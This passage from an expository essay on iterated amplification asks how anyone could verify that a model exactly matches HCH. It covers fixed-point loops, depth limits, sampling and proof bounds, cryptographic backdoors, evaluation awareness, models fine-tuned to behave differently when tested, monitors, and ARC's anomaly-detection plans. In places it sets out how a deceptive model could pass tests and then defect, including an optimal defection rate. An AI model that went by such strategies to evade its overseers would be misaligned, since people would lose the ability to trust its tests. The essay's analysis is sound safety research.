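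People who use a copy of HCH could do the same without any further training. If they generate a million answers and keep the one that scores highest on some measure, the distribution of kept answers diverges from the model's own by at most about 12.8 nats, which falls between the two allowances in the experiment. If an error that the model makes once in a million answers scores well, it then has a good chance of being the answer they keep.

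Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the base model. While the true model of Hugh is among its top models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than Hugh does. An agent kept within a certain divergence of the imitator is therefore at least as close to Hugh. They call this replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and a tight limit on divergence could keep it from using superhuman abilities. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the idea because nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator. An ensemble of networks might be a step towards one, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse using an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

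## How could anyone tell that a model matches HCH exactly?

Nobody can run HCH, so iterated amplification compares M with something that does exist, a person who consults M. Write $H^M(q)$ for H's answer to question $q$ when H can put subquestions to M. M gets a perfect score when

$$M(q) = H^M(q) \quad \text{for every question } q.$$

HCH satisfies this equation by definition. Unfortunately, other models can satisfy it too.

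### Wrong answers with a perfect score

Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a bridge is safe. He doesn't know, so he asks M whether an engineer would approve it, and repeats M's answer. When someone asks him whether an engineer would approve it, he asks M whether the bridge is safe, and repeats the answer. A model that answers yes to both questions gets a perfect score, and so does a model that answers no to both, even though nobody has looked at the bridge.

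The problem is with this version of HCH as much as with the score. Both models fit its definition equally well, so there is no fact about which one matches it.

Hugh could notice a loop, such as A depending on B, B on C, and C on A, if each question came with a list of the questions that led to it. Vaniver suggested this in the comments under Christiano's post. A copy of Hugh who finds his own question on the list can reply that he doesn't know how to make progress.

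In the same comments, cousin_it raised a worse possibility: a text that makes anyone who reads it write out the same text as their own answer. If Hugh consults M at least once on every question, M gets a perfect score by always returning this text, because Hugh copies it into the answer that M is trained to match. In a subtler version, every copy of Hugh in HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof, because the copy below reported it.

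An attack of the kind described in Section 6 has to enter the tree through the original question or one copy's work. The self-copying text needs no such entry point, because every copy gets it from the next one down. Christiano accepts that an endless chain of questions allows many solutions. He replied that if one of them is bad, "you need to do work to rule it out", and he wouldn't count on a training method to find the good one without that work.

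In practice, training starts with a useless model that Hugh ignores, so the first answers are his own. This makes M unlikely to arrive at such a text by accident. But a perfect score at the end of training doesn't show which solution M has reached.

### A limit on depth

A rule removes the extra solutions. Every question carries a counter $d$. Someone who receives a question with counter $d$ may consult M only on questions with counter $d-1$, and someone whose question has counter 0 must answer alone. In the ten-level tree, the counter is 9 at the top and 0 in the bottom row.

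Now suppose that two models, M and M′, both get perfect scores on every question at every counter, and that the score compares joint probabilities over lists of questions as well as single answers. Then the two models must be equivalent, by induction on the counter:

- When the counter is 0, H consults nobody. Both models have to match H's unaided answers, so they match each other.
- Suppose the models agree on every list of questions with counters below $d$. When H answers questions with counters up to $d$, he gets the same help with the same probabilities from either model, so his answers have the same probabilities too. Both models have to match those answers, so they also agree up to $d$.

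In symbols, with $M_d$ for the model's answers at counter $d$,

$$M_0 = H = M'_0, \qquad M_d = H^{M_{d-1}} = H^{M'_{d-1}} = M'_d.$$

The ten-level version of HCH satisfies the same equations, so both models are exact copies of it. The loop about the bridge can't persist, because the chain soon reaches a copy of Hugh who has to answer for himself, probably by saying he doesn't know. The self-copying text can't persist either, unless Hugh would write it without having read it.

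Richard Kennaway, another commenter, proposed a more general rule: Hugh may ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than his own, in an order where every chain of smaller questions ends. The same proof works. Kennaway wasn't sure whether this would help, since the machine would only give the answer Hugh would have reached alone, but faster. The time saved would be considerable, though, if Hugh alone would need three million years.

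The rule has to be strict. Suppose there is no counter, and on both questions about the bridge Hugh repeats M's answer nine times in ten and otherwise gives his own opinion, which is yes 80% of the time. The only solution is now a model that says yes 80% of the time. But consider a model that says yes 30% of the time. Hugh, consulting it, says yes with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.35,$$

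so a gap of five points in the training score conceals an error of fifty.

### Sampling and proof

With the counter in place, M is an exact copy if it passes the comparison on every question. Developers can only test a sample of questions, because each comparison takes a day of Hugh's time and there are about $5 \times 10^{147}$ questions of 100 characters alone, as calculated in Section 3.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) includes a simple model of how much a sample is worth. Suppose M has some fixed chance of behaving unacceptably on each question, every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand, and M has behaved acceptably in $n$ tests. The probability of at least one unacceptable answer in the next $m$ uses is then

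$$1 - \frac{n+1}{n+m+1} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After a billion clean tests, the risk over ten million uses is about 1%, and over another billion uses it is about 50%.

A model that intends to misbehave does about as well as this, provided it can't detect any difference between tests and real use. Let $p$ be its chance of cooperating on each question. It succeeds only if it cooperates on all $n$ tests and then defects at least once on the $m$ real questions, which has probability $p^n(1-p^m)$. This is highest when $p^m = n/(n+m)$, so a model that passes the tests then defects with probability $m/(n+m)$.

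A proof would cover every question, tested or not. But the general problem of deciding whether two programs always give the same output is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Given any program P, we can build two others. One answers no to every question. The other runs P for as many steps as the question has characters, then answers yes if P has finished and no if it hasn't. The two agree on all questions exactly when P never finishes. A program that reliably checked equivalence could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

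A real model accepts questions only up to some length, so someone with unlimited time could check all its answers. The difficulty is time, and the standard comparison is with logic circuits, the networks of simple gates that make up computer chips. Deciding whether two circuits always give the same output is coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, which here is an input on which the circuits differ. It is coNP-complete if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no method for comparing circuits is fast in every case.

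*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that even for simple ReLU networks, it is coNP-complete to prove that two networks' outputs always stay within a chosen distance of each other. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any input makes a network meet certain constraints, which was already known to be hard. It pairs that network with a copy that has an extra component, so that the two differ by the chosen distance only if some input meets the constraints. A fast way to rule out such a difference would therefore also solve the original problem quickly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) gives a similar result for proving that two networks always rank the same answer first.

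These results concern the hardest cases. Engineers routinely prove that real circuits are equivalent, and developers might be able to train M in a way that makes it easier to check. But an equivalence checker compares two programs, and nobody has a program for HCH because nobody has written one that answers questions as Hugh would.

Cryptographic results also show that someone can plant a difference in a model that no feasible amount of output testing will find. Hubinger gives an example from Christiano in which a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but testers who haven't factored the number can't write the question that would expose the model. If someone publishes the factors years later, an ordinary question may contain them and trigger the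 misbehavior.

### A mathematical property or a test?

A 2024 discussion on LessWrong was about the difference between a machine matching a person and passing a test of whether it matches. *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, the post that started the discussion, defines a strong form of the Turing test in which a machine passes as a copy of a particular person if no detector can statistically distinguish their outputs, even with many copies of each and a year to watch them. The detector can combine people and machines, up to a total of $10^{30}$ computing operations.

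The author then imagines replacing the people who run the world with such machines, one at a time, starting with the president of the United States. If a replacement made a detectable difference to events, the rest of the world would have served as a detector, and the machine would have failed the test. So a world run by machines that pass the test would turn out as it would have under people, and this outcome meets one of the author's definitions of aligned AI.

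A critic replied that a clever AI would realize it was being tested and behave like the person until it was free to do otherwise. The author answered that such an AI would fail the test, because it wouldn't act as the person would under all circumstances. The critic thought this misused the word "test", which means "something you do before it matters". If a job applicant passes a bank's test of trustworthiness and later empties the vault, nobody would say that the applicant had failed the test. The author answered that passing is "a purely mathematical criterion", like a building's center of mass, which exists whether or not anyone measures it.

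The critic asks how anyone would find out whether M matches HCH. Describing that premise, as the author does, doesn't answer the question. The author also proposed picking the smallest model that imitates the person, on the grounds that a minimal model has no room for exotic behavior. This depends on whether honest imitators are simpler than deceptive ones, a dispute that Section 7 leaves unresolved.

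In the second, more useful part of the critic's bank example, the bank also advertises the job on a private forum for con artists who are masterful actors. Its test would then be almost worthless, and it would do better not to attract them. The equivalent for a model is to ask how the developers trained it, as well as how it performed.

The author's argument also has a gap, because the strong test limits how much computation the detector can use but not how much happens in the world. By a common rough estimate, a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second, so eight billion people do about $2.5 \times 10^{32}$ in a year, or 250 times the detector's limit. Events might therefore depend on differences that no permitted detector could find. Differences too small to detect in one replacement could also add up over billions of replacements.

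### Models that suspect a test

Current models often suspect that someone is testing them. In Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readouts linked this suspicion to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still match HCH, because Hugh would also suspect some questions of being tests, and an exact copy would respond to them as he and his copies do. But a model's good answers when it suspects a test are weaker evidence of how it answers when it doesn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) met this problem when it tested Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither model spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI tried only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the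 models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Apollo Research (2026), which also evaluates models, expects this awareness to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at hiding it.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the difficulty formally. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two complete descriptions of how a model behaves in every situation, and let $P_\theta(D)$ be the probability that the evaluator's tests produce the data $D$. If

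$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every possible } D,$$

then no way of analyzing the results can tell the two apart, and repeating the same tests won't help. They could still differ completely outside the tests. This can happen whenever the model's behavior depends on some signal that correlates with being tested, such as the style of the prompts, even if the signal is unreliable.

To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro built one by ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. It complied perfectly when the prompt announced an evaluation, but diverged when the prompt conveyed the same purpose only implicitly. This is little evidence of how often normal training produces such a model, because this one was trained to have the flaw. Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need evidence beyond a model's inputs and outputs.

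### Reading what nobody has asked about

A payroll program with a line that stops all payments in 2030 will pass every test that uses this year's date. A programmer who reads the code can find the line without thinking to test 2030. Similarly, a model's internals can provide evidence about how it would answer questions that nobody has asked it.

Researchers can already read some relevant facts from inside models. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, which sort inputs into two groups by a weighted sum of a model's internal signals. Their probes separated test prompts from real-use prompts inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes also correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model already represents those evaluations as artificial.

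Anthropic's 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 also comes from looking inside the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. The figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behavior. So these readouts show that something is affecting the test results, but not what the model would do in real use.

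### Techniques for the worst case

In 2018, Christiano set out his hopes for the worst case in more detail than in his reply to Yudkowsky. He worried mainly about malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, and much less about honest mistakes.

In adversarial training, developers train an opponent to find inputs on which the model fails, then train the model on those inputs. The opponent may miss some, however hard it searches. Christiano imagined that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year of searching would then find about 24 failures, and a thousand times as much searching would find only about ten more. The world is far more complicated than any training process, so it may well produce an input that causes the next failure.

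Verification means proving that no input causes a failure, which requires a specification, an exact statement of what counts as a failure. Christiano suggested building the specification for amplification in stages, though he thought the lack of one looked unfixable at first. If developers had a trusted model of Hugh, they could verify that the first M matches it, then verify that the next M matches Hugh consulting the first, and so on. This is the induction on the counter, with a formal check at each step in place of a perfect score. A commenter objected that verification usually needs unlimited fast access to the specification, while this one would take a lot of computation to consult. Christiano thought that a slower specification would only somewhat increase the computation needed for verification. Neither had numbers, and the coNP results suggest that verification could take an enormous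 amount of computation unless the developers design M to be checkable.

Transparency means understanding how the model works. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. After a few generations, every human the aliens test solves every problem given. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans work only because they think they will die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape.

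He also gives a reason to think inspectors could find a malign failure without knowing what triggers it. Gradient descent makes part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it has to use parts of the model that were already active on training questions, but that do something bad under certain conditions. Inspectors could therefore study M as it answers familiar questions. The argument is promising, though Christiano called the subject "extremely subtle". It also applies better to a schemer that arises in training than to a difference that someone plants in the finished weights.

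If inspectors find a problem, developers will want to train it away. Christiano warned that after many rounds of this, they might remove only the failures they understand. Something similar may have happened since. *where we are on evaluation awareness* says that Anthropic accidentally trained against the written reasoning of both Mythos and Opus 4.7, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. The post also describes a shift towards models recognizing tests without saying so.

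None of the three techniques has yet produced the assurance that Christiano wanted. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers still can't guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. They also find that many properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Describing a question instead of writing it

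Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training, which develops an idea of Christiano's, combines the search for failures with transparency. The opponent only has to describe an input that would make M misbehave, rather than write one. For example, testers can describe an input as "containing the factors of RSA-2048", even though they can't write such an input themselves.

An overseer then estimates how likely the described situation is in real use and how likely M is to behave unacceptably in it. Writing $\alpha$ for a description, the overall risk is roughly

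$$\Pr(\text{unacceptable}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; \Pr(\alpha)\,\Pr(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha),$$

and training penalizes M for it. If one question in ten million will contain the factors and M would misbehave on 90% of those, the estimate is $9 \times 10^{-8}$. A description such as "a situation in which M would kill everyone" gets little weight if such situations are unlikely.

To estimate the last factor, the overseer has to examine M's internals, because it can't test M on the question. Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of M itself, so it should recognize every condition that M can recognize. But it could also share M's faults, so Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that developers already trust. If this overseer finds unacceptable behavior, developers can search the saved versions for the point where the behavior began and retrain from just before it. The scheme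 still depends on transparency tools that M can't fool.

Even if it worked, relaxed adversarial training wouldn't show that M matches HCH exactly. It aims only for acceptable behavior, which includes honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting. A model could pass and still disagree with HCH about thousands of bridges. Acceptable behavior is a much easier target than an exact match, and it may be enough for developers who mainly fear a deliberate catastrophe.

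### Can different mechanisms look the same from inside?

Suppose M answers that a bridge is safe, as HCH would. M may have computed what HCH would say, or it may be giving good answers only until it has a chance to do harm. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, asked whether someone with access to a model's internals can always efficiently tell apart two mechanisms that produce the same output.

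Christiano's test case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether $n$ is prime by choosing a number $a$ and seeing whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, but so does $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$, whatever $a$ is, because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561. Composite numbers that pass for every $a$ are called Carmichael numbers. Someone who knew only the Fermat test could not tell 561 from a prime.

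Better tests for primes exist, so this isn't a true counterexample, but people used the Fermat test long before they had a reliable and fast alternative. Christiano knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms give the same output and no known efficient method can tell them apart. But he gave about a 20% chance that a general version of the claim is both true and strong enough for ARC's purpose. That version would have to hold for every kind of computation, and failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

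ARC hoped to use this to detect anomalies by flagging any answer that looked good for an unusual reason. By 2026 the idea was "mostly on the back burner", according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC employee's personal account. Nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

ARC's main plan is now close to Hubinger's. ARC wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior from the model's structure and then train the model to lower that estimate. The guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. The post illustrates this with whole numbers up to $2^{30}$. Each number scores $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 1,000 checked numbers have scores that add up to 40. A pollster would estimate 0.04. ARC's kind of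 estimator starts from a structural reason to expect an average near zero and uses the 1,000 scores only to account for the numbers checked, which gives $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. Similarly, this kind of estimator would treat a thousand good answers from M as evidence about only those thousand questions. The structural assumption could be wrong, and ARC hopes that someone could then point out the missing structure and correct the estimate.

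For some simple networks with random weights, ARC has an estimator of this kind that is more efficient than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights that the estimator must account for. The post says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this type.

Reading the finished weights may also not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were that opaque, inspecting them would be no better than testing the model. ARC therefore plans to watch the whole training process and record each new structure as it forms. For a copy of HCH, this would mean monitoring every round of amplification, since a structure could form in an early round and pass to later models.

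ARC's plan also needs something to compare the model with. In the post, this is a mathematically well-defined function that scores the model's outputs, and it can be far too slow to run. Depth-limited HCH comes close to being such a function, but its definition includes a person, and nobody knows how to define a person mathematically.
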